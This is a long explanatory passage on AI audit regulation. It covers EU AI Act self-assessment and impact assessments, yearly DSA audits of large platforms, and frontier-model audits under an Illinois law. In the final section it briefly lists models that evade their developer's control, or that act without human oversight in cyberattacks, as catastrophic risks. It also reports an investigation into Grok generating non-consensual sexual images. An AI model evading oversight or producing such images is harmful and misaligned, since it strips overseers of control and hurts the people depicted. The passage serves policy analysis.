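A system with a listed use isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it doesn't materially influence a decision. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as putting CVs into a common format.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
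- It looks for patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless someone properly reviews it. A school could use such a system to check whether a teacher had graded inconsistently.
- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by translating documents.

The exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things like their behaviour, reliability or finances. The bank's model does this, so the bank can't use the exemption by arguing that a loan officer makes the final decision. Amsterdam's Smart Check would probably also have been high-risk. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page includes systems that determine whether people are entitled to benefits, and although Smart Check only chose whom to investigate, it did so by profiling them.

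The developer decides whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on sale, show it to the authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus kept the registration requirement but removed the summary of the developer's reasons from the entry. A job seeker will therefore be able to see which condition the developer relies on, but not why the developer thinks the system meets that condition.

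As with any Ladder, the developer often gains from a low rating. Clear examples would leave developers less room to interpret the rules in their own favor. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with examples by February 2026, but the Commission missed that deadline. According to its page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, it took comments on a draft until 23 July 2026. It's unclear whether it has adopted a final version.

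### What the developer has to show

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. These requirements are the same for both routes, but they raise different questions for a robot than for a loan model.

| Requirement | Surgical robot | Credit model |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | What happens if smoke hides an artery from the camera? | Which applicants might the model wrongly reject? |
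| Data | Do the recordings include patients with unusual anatomy? | Do the records include people with short credit histories? |
| Documents and logs | Can an investigator find out why the arm moved? | Can the bank reconstruct last year's scores? |
| Instructions and human oversight | Can the surgeon take over immediately? | Does the loan officer know when to distrust a score? |
| Accuracy, robustness and security | How often does the system miss an artery? | Do the scores still predict defaults in a recession? |

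The developer also needs a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products.

The Act sets no numerical threshold for most of these requirements. Accuracy must be "appropriate", and the developer must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take suitable steps against them. The bank in the earlier example, which approved minority applicants at 0.67 times the majority's rate, would have to examine the gap, but the Act doesn't specify an acceptable ratio.

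Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the details. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request, and a developer that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. The standards are late, and the Omnibus cites this delay and the slow appointment of national authorities among its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. It is unclear how many are ready now. Without them, an auditor can check that the bank tested for bias but has little basis for saying that it tested enough.

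The Omnibus did make bias testing easier in one respect. EU law generally restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, but developers and deployers may now use it to detect and correct bias if no other data would do. They must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it afterwards. An EU bank could therefore measure the gap from real records instead of estimating applicants' ethnicity, as US lenders often do. The ban on sharing the data could make it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the test.

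### Self-assessment and outside review

Organisations called notified bodies carry out outside reviews. They are mostly private firms, and national authorities approve them for particular kinds of product. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out when a developer needs one, though the Omnibus has since amended some of these rules.

| Kind of high-risk system | Who assesses it before use |
|---|---|
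| Most listed uses, including lending, hiring, welfare and critical infrastructure | The developer |
| Listed biometric uses, such as finding a face in a crowd | The developer, if it fully applies harmonised standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Medical devices, lifts, toys and similar products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body |
| Cars, aircraft and machinery | Whoever the sector's own rules require; the Act's requirements don't apply directly |

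For the credit model, the bank follows the procedure in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* (2024). It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, uses its technical documents to assess whether the model does too, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match those documents. It then signs a declaration and enters the model in the EU database. No outsider has to review any of this first. This is less independent than model validation in US banks, because the Act doesn't require the people who assess the model to be different from those who built it.

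The robot's maker has to satisfy a notified body, which examines the AI as part of its review of the whole robot. Under the Act, the reviewers can see the training and test data where relevant, demand more tests, and run their own if the maker's aren't good enough. As a last resort, they can ask for the trained model. This is close to the white-box access that internal teams usually have. The Omnibus also applied another part of the Act's outside-review procedure to such products, under which the notified body periodically audits the maker's quality management. Unlike the bank's self-assessment, the check on the robot is effectively a third-party audit, because an independent reviewer applies legal criteria and has access to the evidence.

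Developers of biometric systems need an outside review until harmonised standards are published, after which they can choose to assess their own systems. When a police system needs an outside review, a public authority carries it out instead of a notified body. Software that only confirms a person's identity, such as a phone's face unlock, isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Product law doesn't always require an outside review either. Some laws, including the one on toys, let manufacturers avoid one by applying harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The Omnibus confirms that manufacturers keep this option when they add high-risk AI to such a product, provided they also apply standards that cover the AI. The Omnibus also moved machinery into the last row of the table. A factory robot will follow machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements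 by 2 August 2028. The surgical robot stays under the Act because it is a medical device.

### Why most listed uses are self-assessed

In the Act's preamble, the legislators explained that they limited outside reviews of the listed uses at first because Europe's professional certifiers had experience with product safety, and these uses carried different risks. A firm that knows how to check whether a robot can injure a patient may not know how to check whether a loan model is fair. If thousands of developers had needed certificates from a few inexperienced firms, they might have waited a long time for reviews of little value.

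A system of certifiers for products existed before the AI Act. The European Commission's draft guidelines explain that EU product law lets manufacturers assess simple, low-risk products themselves and requires outside involvement as risk and complexity grow. The AI Act builds on those decisions. Surgical robots, for example, already needed outside review before the Act.

In a 2021 joint opinion on the draft law, the EU's data protection authorities argued that an outside body, rather than the company itself, should generally assess high-risk AI before it goes on sale. A company that assesses its own system has an interest in passing it. Mistakes can also be harder to notice than in medicine, because an injured patient knows that something went wrong, while people whom a loan model wrongly rejects usually can't see the mistake.

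The critics' case is stronger because the division doesn't match the size of the danger. An AI system that keeps a city's water or electricity supply running safely is a listed use, so its developer assesses it, although a failure could hurt far more people than a fault in one robot. The division therefore depends more on which industries already had certifiers than on safety or rights. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) also find blind spots in the regulations in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, a study of how the choice of procedure affects the requirements for assessors.

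Companies that assess their own systems are still subject to control by national authorities, which can demand the documents and data after a system goes on sale and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. Outside reviewers have a conflict of interest, since the developer generally chooses and pays the notified body. New York's bias auditors have the same conflict.

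The shortage of qualified reviewers justified starting slowly, but it doesn't justify exempting lending and hiring from outside review for good. The Act lets the Commission extend outside review to the other listed uses, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Hiring and welfare would be sensible places to start, because applicants have little chance of discovering an error themselves. But the Commission can't learn how well self-assessment works until companies begin doing it in December 2027.

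### Changes and monitoring after sale

A developer has to repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects whether the system meets the requirements or gives it a new purpose. If the robot's maker adapts the artery detector for operations on children, the detector needs a new assessment because its purpose has changed. If the bank adds data on applicants' spending to its model, it would probably have to assess the model again, because the data might introduce a bias even though the purpose is the same.

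Changes to a system that keeps learning don't count if the developer described them in advance and they were part of the original assessment. The robot's maker could plan to let the detector learn from new operations, within limits the notified body has seen. This resembles the change control plans the FDA accepts. The bank, however, sets the limits itself and also decides whether a change stays within them.

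The developer must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, following a written plan. The Omnibus dropped the proposed compulsory format for this plan and requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027.

The Act requires "serious incidents" to be reported to the authorities, normally within 15 days. These include deaths, serious injuries and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the bank discovers that its model illegally discriminates against women, it has to report this. The robot's maker reports injuries under medical device law, so the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights laws.

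Each rejected loan looks normal on its own, unlike a damaged artery, which is hard to overlook, so the bank will find such a violation only if it looks for one. Applicants can help a little, because the bank has to tell them that it uses a high-risk system and, if a decision seriously affects them, explain the system's role in it on request.

### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

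A conformity assessment can't cover everything that may go wrong when someone uses the system. Some deployers must therefore also forecast its effects on people's rights before they first use it. The rules are in the European Commission's *Article 27*, and they apply to three groups:

- public bodies that use a system from the list
- private companies that provide public services and use a system from the list
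- any company that uses AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance

Systems that help run critical infrastructure are exempt from the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. Systems that are high-risk only because of product law are also exempt, so even a public hospital doesn't need an assessment for a surgical robot. Most private employers are exempt too, so a warehouse company could use a high-risk tool to screen CVs without writing down how it might affect applicants' rights.

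The bank is not exempt, and its assessment must contain six elements. The answers here are invented.

| Element | What the bank might write |
|---|---|
| (a) The process in which the bank will use the system | The model scores every application for a personal loan, and a loan officer decides the cases with middling scores. |
| (b) How long and how often | For three years, on about 50,000 applications a year. |
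| (c) Who is likely to be affected | Applicants, including young people and recent immigrants, who tend to have short credit histories. |
| (d) The specific risks of harm to them | The model may overestimate the risk of lending to people with short histories, who then have to borrow elsewhere at higher rates. |
| (e) Human oversight | Loan officers can overrule any score, and each handles at most 30 cases a day. |
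| (f) What the bank will do if the harm occurs | The head of lending can suspend the model, and a separate team handles complaints. |

The fourth element is the hardest because an honest answer would need a figure for each group, though the bank could satisfy the wording with a sentence like the one in the table. The bank can easily fill in the fifth, but the answer is hard to verify, like American insurers' assurances about human involvement.

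The bank sends the results to the authority that supervises it under the Act, normally its financial regulator. The bank can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, but has to update it if something changes. The Omnibus also lets the bank refer to, or copy from, the impact assessment that EU data protection law already requires for risky uses of personal data, though that assessment may contain little about who gets a loan.

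The assessment differs from an audit. The bank writes it about its own plans, before the model is in use. It has no baseline to meet, so the bank can't fail, and the bank doesn't need the authority's approval to go ahead. Article 27 doesn't require it to consult applicants. Public bodies generally have to put a summary in the EU database, but a private bank does not.

In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published a voluntary checklist written by Gemma Galdon Clavell of Eticas. It describes an actual audit, in which the auditor collects documents about the model, maps how it fits into the organisation, identifies where bias could enter and tests for it. The auditor may also probe the system from outside, and finally publishes a report. An auditor who used the checklist at the bank could check whether the forecast in element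 (d) had come true.

The Act requires the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the law, to produce a template questionnaire for the rights assessment. In July 2026 the Omnibus listed this as still to be done, and it is unclear whether the AI Office has published the template since. Banks have until December 2027, but a late template would leave them little time to check whether they have the data to answer it.

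### What developers and users told the Fundamental Rights Agency

A system that depends so much on self-assessment needs people who know how to assess risks to rights. In *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) examined whether the people involved have this knowledge. The researchers reviewed existing work and did fieldwork in 2024 through interviews and focus groups (van der Have, *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, 2025). They held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden (Agence Europe, *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment*). The interviewees were developers, users and experts in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits.

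FRA (2025) reported that many people who work with high-risk AI don't know how to assess or reduce the risks to fundamental rights systematically. The agency also warned that the Act's broad definitions of AI and of high-risk systems could create loopholes. The exemption for minor tasks could well be one, because a company that doesn't recognise a risk to rights can sincerely conclude that its system poses none.

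Thirty-eight interviews can't show how common the problem is across Europe, and none of the five areas was banking, where companies have validated models for years. The interviews also took place while the EU was adopting the Act, so some of the confusion may have been about a law nobody had yet had time to study. Even so, the findings weaken the case for self-assessment. Legislators limited outside review partly because certifiers lacked experience with these risks, but self-assessment doesn't solve this if many developers lack that experience too. Better standards and a good template might help, but both were still missing when legislators postponed the rules.

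### Systems already in use before the deadlines

Many systems will remain exempt for years after the high-risk rules take effect. Under the Omnibus, the rules don't apply to a system that was on the market or in use before the relevant deadline unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If the bank starts using its model in November 2027, it needs neither a conformity assessment nor a rights assessment, but it needs both if it starts in January 2028.

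For products, whether the Act's requirements apply depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on sale. The robot's maker could sell one robot in July 2028 and keep selling identical ones for a decade without meeting the Act's requirements for the artery detector, although medical device law would still apply. This avoids making manufacturers recertify unchanged products, but it also gives them a reason to launch early and leave the design unchanged, even where an update would make the system safer or fairer.

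The bank will probably lose its exemption sooner, because credit models need rebuilding as borrowers and the economy change. It is less clear whether retraining a model on new data, with the same inputs and method, counts as a significant change in design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if no one has changed them. A welfare office that installs a risk model in January 2027 could therefore use it for more than three and a half years before the Act requires anyone to assess it.

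## The EU's yearly audits of large online platforms

Most developers of high-risk systems will carry out their own conformity assessments under the AI Act. But the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms and search engines, requires each of the largest services to hire an independent auditor at least once a year to examine the service while people are using it.

The yearly audit covers the whole service, so it is only partly an AI audit. The auditor has to look at the systems that recommend videos, choose advertisements and find illegal posts, but also checks whether the terms and conditions exist in every EU language and whether staff answer complaints on time.

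### Services with 45 million users

Coverage depends on the number of users. The European Commission can designate a service as "very large" if at least 45 million people in the EU use it in an average month. That is about 10% of the EU's population (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Designated services include social networks, online shops, search engines, pornography sites and Wikipedia.

In Mökander's terms, this user threshold is an unusually clear Switch, because nobody has to decide what counts as AI or how risky it is. The drawback is that a platform with 40 million users doesn't need an audit even if its recommender system is more dangerous than YouTube's.

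On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, making it the first AI chatbot designated under the Digital Services Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The auditor then has a year to finish the first report, so it should be ready around the end of 2027.

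It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the auditor will examine. OpenAI reported 159.1 million EU users of ChatGPT's search function, but the chatbot answers many questions without searching the web. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If it doesn't count, an auditor might examine what ChatGPT tells a teenager about self-harm when it searches the web, but not when it answers without searching.

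### Elections, health and children in one audit

Before the auditor arrives, the platform has to assess its own systemic risks, which are risks that arise from how the service is built and used. It does this every year, and also before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 34 of the DSA puts them in four groups:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including free expression, privacy, equal treatment and media pluralism
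- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- gender-based violence, and harm to public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The platform must consider how its recommender, moderation and advertising systems affect these risks, and Article 35 requires it to reduce them. The auditor checks whether the platform complies with both articles, many narrower duties and any official codes of conduct it has signed. The audit report that Google (2025) published for its app store, Google Play, lists more than 60 obligations.

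### What the auditor may see and conclude

Article 37 of the DSA requires the audit, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules. The platform chooses the auditor, who must be independent of it and know how to audit algorithms. The platform must then give the auditor all the data they need, including personal data, and access to its staff, offices, computer systems and test environments. Few auditors in the earlier cases had this much access.

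The auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", which the rules define as high but not absolute. (This is separate from the assurance levels that researchers have proposed for frontier AI developers.) For each obligation, the auditor chooses one of three conclusions:

- Positive: the platform complied.
- Positive with comments: the platform complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks on the platform's own benchmarks.
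- Negative: the platform did not comply.

One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, even if the platform meets 59 of 60 obligations. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance has to explain why. The auditor makes recommendations wherever a conclusion isn't fully positive. The platform responds in an audit implementation report, where it can reject a recommendation if it gives its reasons.

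The rules are weaker on testing. The auditor must analyse information about the algorithms, but has to test them only if there are "reasonable doubts" about compliance or the auditor considers a test necessary. An auditor who trusts the platform's documents can therefore finish the audit without testing the algorithms.

### How EY audited YouTube

EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, carried out YouTube's first audit, which was published at the end of 2024. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) describes what EY did.

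Platforms have to tell users the main factors that determine what their recommender systems show. EY read the documentation and code for YouTube's recommender system and found that the main factors matched the ones on YouTube's public information page. This was a substantive check that an outside researcher couldn't have done.

EY was less thorough with the risk assessment. It inspected how YouTube had scored the probability and severity of each risk, and the reasons YouTube gave. It also read YouTube's account of how people might manipulate the service, and found the account appropriate. Holznagel infers from the wording that EY did not estimate any of the risks itself.

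EY also said it expressed no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, because algorithms can be biased or work imprecisely. Holznagel replies that these possible flaws are a reason to test the algorithms. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain statements similar to EY's.

Such an audit can miss dangers to users. Suppose, for example, that a video platform says its recommendations depend mainly on watch time, likes and subscriptions. The auditor finds all three in the code and gives a positive conclusion. A researcher then opens 100 accounts as 14-year-olds and watches one dieting video on each. An hour later, 30 of the accounts are getting mostly videos about extreme weight loss. The platform's statement is still true, but it doesn't cover this danger. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) proposed basing audits on risk scenarios, which would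 lead an auditor to run this kind of test.

### Three rounds of results

EY, KPMG and Deloitte audited 17 of the 19 services in the first round, according to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025). KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares that round with the second, which covered 23 services. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the system looks.

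Auditors gave a negative overall opinion on 84% of services in the first round and 83% in the second. In the second round, 19 services got a negative opinion, Snapchat got a positive one with comments, and only the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive one. EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram.

Counted by obligation, negative conclusions fell from 11% to 6%, and fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. These percentages exclude obligations that auditors declined to judge, so the average improves when a platform's new auditor declines to judge an obligation that the previous one judged negatively.

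The second-round results differed widely between obligations:

| Obligation | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce systemic risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Protect minors | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Explain the recommender system | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer recommendations without profiling | 77% | 18% | 0% | 5% |
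| Tell people what happened to content they reported | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

Auditors were most critical of the last duty, where they can check whether a message was sent and what it contained. They were much more lenient on risk assessment, where they would have to decide what counts as a good assessment.

Some of the changes between rounds may also reflect differences in grading and counting. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative conclusion in the first round and had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second. But in the second round, Wikipedia's auditor graded whole articles of the law, and KPMG counted each grade once for every obligation in the article.

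The third round of reports is still coming out, and some were missing on 1 December 2026, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026) in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and push people towards less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, has already rejected the argument and given Pornhub a negative conclusion on protecting minors for the second year running.

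### Obligations under investigation

Auditors often decline to judge the obligations that matter most. In the first round of audits, EY reached no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations, including those on minors, illegal content and systemic risks. KPMG left out six of TikTok's, including those on minors and systemic risks. The Commission was already investigating both platforms.

EY explained that the Commission might have important evidence that EY hadn't seen. An industry group that includes EY, KPMG and Deloitte recommends this approach. The audit rules partly support it, since they let an auditor withhold a conclusion for lack of assurance. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them.

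Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that lets auditors skip an obligation because of an investigation. EY also said that Facebook had cooperated fully, so Facebook had not withheld the evidence. His argument is convincing because, under the audit rules, outside warnings can create the "reasonable doubts" that oblige an auditor to run tests, so an investigation should lead to more auditing.

FTI's first-round audit of X showed that an auditor could judge disputed obligations during a Commission investigation. The Commission had been investigating X since December 2023, but FTI still gave negative conclusions on both assessing and reducing systemic risks. It found that X hadn't properly examined how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but never produced it.

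X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, partly because the Commission might eventually disagree with them. It then replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group, which reached no conclusion on matters the Commission was investigating. Changing auditors is legal, and some EU audit rules require it periodically. But a platform has little reason to worry about its next audit if it can replace a critical auditor with one whose policy is to reach no conclusion on matters under investigation.

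### What the Commission found

The Commission's own investigations have found serious problems in areas that auditors had declined to judge, most clearly at TikTok. In July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings that TikTok had failed to keep children's accounts private from adults (Euronews, *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults*, 2026). A Russian-language article based on Reuters, *TikTok обвинили в нарушении закона о цифровых услугах ЕС*, adds that strangers could find even private accounts through other users' contact lists, without an account of their own. TikTok could still contest these findings. In November the European Commission (2026) announced another preliminary finding against the company.

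An auditor with a phone could have made the same check of the contact list without a regulator's powers, but KPMG had reached no conclusion on TikTok's protection of minors in the first round of audits.

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* attributes the fine to poor transparency about advertising and a verification badge that misled users. BDO's audit of X, published about a week earlier, reached no negative conclusion on any obligation, but its overall opinion was negative because of the open investigations. The Commission has also fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In the first round of audits, AliExpress's auditor had declined to judge how the site handled systemic risks.

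In most cases the auditors said nothing about these faults, so they did not clear the platforms of them. Auditors are also sometimes quicker than the Commission. In 2024 FTI reported faults in how X managed its systemic risks, whereas the Commission still hadn't decided whether X managed them properly two years after opening its investigation.

### Who decides what counts as a pass

The DSA uses many words that need a definition, such as "timely", "frequently" and "effective". In its audit of Facebook, EY used the text of the law as its criteria and added Facebook's own definitions where these existed. Under their contract, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law.

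Facebook therefore defined some of the standards it was audited against. The law requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" way, which Facebook defined as within 72 hours. Platforms must also suspend people who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook took this to mean at least seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the person for 24 hours. Holznagel found no case where EY called one of Facebook's definitions inadequate.

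Auditors have no shared benchmarks, so the same conclusion can mean different things in different audits. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms checked the duty to let influencers label paid posts. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors interpreted the duty differently and some checked it more rigorously than others. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examined the audits of 19 services and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency practices.

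Platforms can also choose how to describe a risk. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, produced sexual images of people without their consent. In its 2026 risk assessment, X acknowledged that AI makes such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treated them as images that people make elsewhere and post on X.

Critics also object that the people who might challenge these definitions have no role in the audit. The auditor must check whether a platform discussed its assumptions with the groups most at risk, but doesn't have to consult those groups itself. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, count audits by hired firms as second-party audits and warn of "audit washing", where an auditor serves its client's interests. They want journalists and campaign groups to have access to the data as well.

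Civil society groups have also been disappointed by the platforms' own risk assessments. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) concludes that the assessments are unlikely to make platforms meaningfully accountable. In EPD's *The Digital Services Act*, two groups compare the first two sets of published reports and find no meaningful progress on risks to elections and public debate.

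Approved outside researchers can now apply for platforms' internal data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Such findings become part of the audit only if the auditor decides to use them.

### Would a narrower audit be better?

The European Commission defended flexible audit rules by arguing that marketplaces, social networks and search engines are too different to audit with a single method. A short list of precise tests, like the one New York City adopted for hiring tools, would give auditors less room for leniency and let readers compare platforms.

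A better defence is that many risks come from the way parts of a service work together. Neither a test of TikTok's recommender system nor a check that the privacy setting worked on each child's own profile would have revealed the problem with the private accounts. Similarly, X leaves borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people, which it treated purely as a safety measure. FTI pointed out that this policy could also increase risk, because the posts stay on the site. An auditor who tested only whether X removes illegal posts would have had no reason to consider this.

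The wide scope therefore seems right, but it needs firmer criteria. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors are a promising start. Under them, for example, a platform can't rely on users stating their own age, and AI chatbots should not switch on automatically. The guidelines aren't binding, but Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their child protection measures with them. The Commission could issue similar guidelines for other risks, such as harm to media pluralism. It should also tell auditors to assess compliance with obligations it is already investigating, because otherwise firmer criteria won't help where it suspects a problem.

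## Audits of frontier AI developers for catastrophic risk

An auditor of a hiring tool or a credit model knows what the system is for, but a single general-purpose model can rank CVs for an employer, draft credit memos for a bank, summarise patients' records for a hospital and write software for a criminal. New York City's hiring law might apply to ranking CVs and medical device law to summarising patients' records, but a law about one use gives nobody a reason to examine everything the model can do.

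Some of a model's dangers hardly depend on its intended use. If a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it is dangerous whether the developer sells it as a tutor or as a coding assistant. It may be dangerous even before the developer sells it, because the developer's staff can use it long before customers do.

### Governance, model and application audits

Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) gave one of the first systematic answers in *Auditing large language models*. Large language models are the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The proposal has three layers:

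- A governance audit examines the developer, including its procedures, its records of how it built the model, and who is responsible for what.
- A model audit tests the model after its initial training but before release, for qualities such as robustness, security and truthfulness.
- An application audit examines a product built on the model, including its effects on users over time.

Each auditor can use the others' findings. If a model auditor finds that a model underrates people who have been out of work, an auditor of a CV-screening tool built on that model knows to test for this. If the auditors of ten such tools find the same fault, the governance auditor can ask the developer why its staff had not noticed it.

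This only works if auditors share their findings, which the proposal couldn't force them to do. US states have since passed laws mainly on the governance layer, and only for a few extreme risks.

### Which developers Illinois covers

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The bill passed the Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's record of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026).

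The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of a developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations and if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The count of computing operations includes later refinements such as fine-tuning. A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning has used 1.1 × 10^26, so its model is covered. A start-up with the same model and $400 million in revenue would have to publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it wouldn't need an audit.

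This Switch is easy to apply, but neither number measures danger. A developer with a more efficient training method could build an equally capable model and stay below the threshold.

### What counts as catastrophic

The audit is about "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways:

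- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight and either carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, lawful activities of the federal government, and harm from other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

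| Event | Within the definition? |
|---|---|
| A model gives a terrorist expert help with a virus that kills 200 people | Yes |
| An unsupervised AI agent carries out a cyberattack that destroys $2 billion of property | Yes |
| A criminal directs a model through every step of the same attack | Probably not, because a person oversees it |
| A model's bad medical advice kills 60 people in 60 separate cases | No, because there is no single incident |
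| A model ranks women's CVs too low at 400 employers | No, because nobody dies and no property is lost |

The third case is a surprising gap because its victims would suffer the same damage as those in the second. In the last case, hiring bias falls outside the audit no matter how many people it affects.

### An audit of the developer's own promises

The act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the developer must explain how it decides whether a model is dangerously capable, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) from theft. It must also explain how it manages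 the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

Each year, an independent third party must check whether the developer has complied with this part of the act. The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, published a report on each new model no later than the model's release, and sent the state a summary of any assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The same part bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to consider those as well. The audit doesn't have to cover the duties to report incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, because they are in other parts of the act.

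The act requires a developer to have thresholds for dangerous capabilities but doesn't set them. Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that scores above 60% on a test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons, then releases one that scores 55%. A more cautious rival sets its limit at 40% but releases a model that scores 45%. The auditors would have to report that only the rival broke its promise, even though its model is less dangerous.

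A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The first developer could therefore raise its limit to 70% if its next model scored 65%. Facebook similarly defined some of the standards for its own platform audit.

Still, the act turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. The Illinois General Assembly set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a developer's first violation, such as skipping the audit or failing to follow its framework, and $3 million for each later one. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. Every developer that needs an audit has annual revenue of more than $500 million, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2% of that revenue, and a bad audit report would probably do more harm to the developer.

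### What the Illinois auditor sees and reports

The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it has published. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid notes or copies. The act doesn't explicitly give the auditor a right to test the model, so an auditor who wanted to repeat the weapons test might have to persuade the developer that the model counts as necessary material.

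The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements where needed. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. The report, which the lead auditor signs, names the people who took part, discloses their conflicts of interest, and describes the method and the information they reviewed.

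Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. State officials also receive the redacted version.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit from 2026 and given the state's Attorney General access to the unredacted report on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and set up a working group on frontier models instead, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed.

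### California, New York and the EU code

That later bill became California's current law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but neither requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, because the developers do business in all three states.

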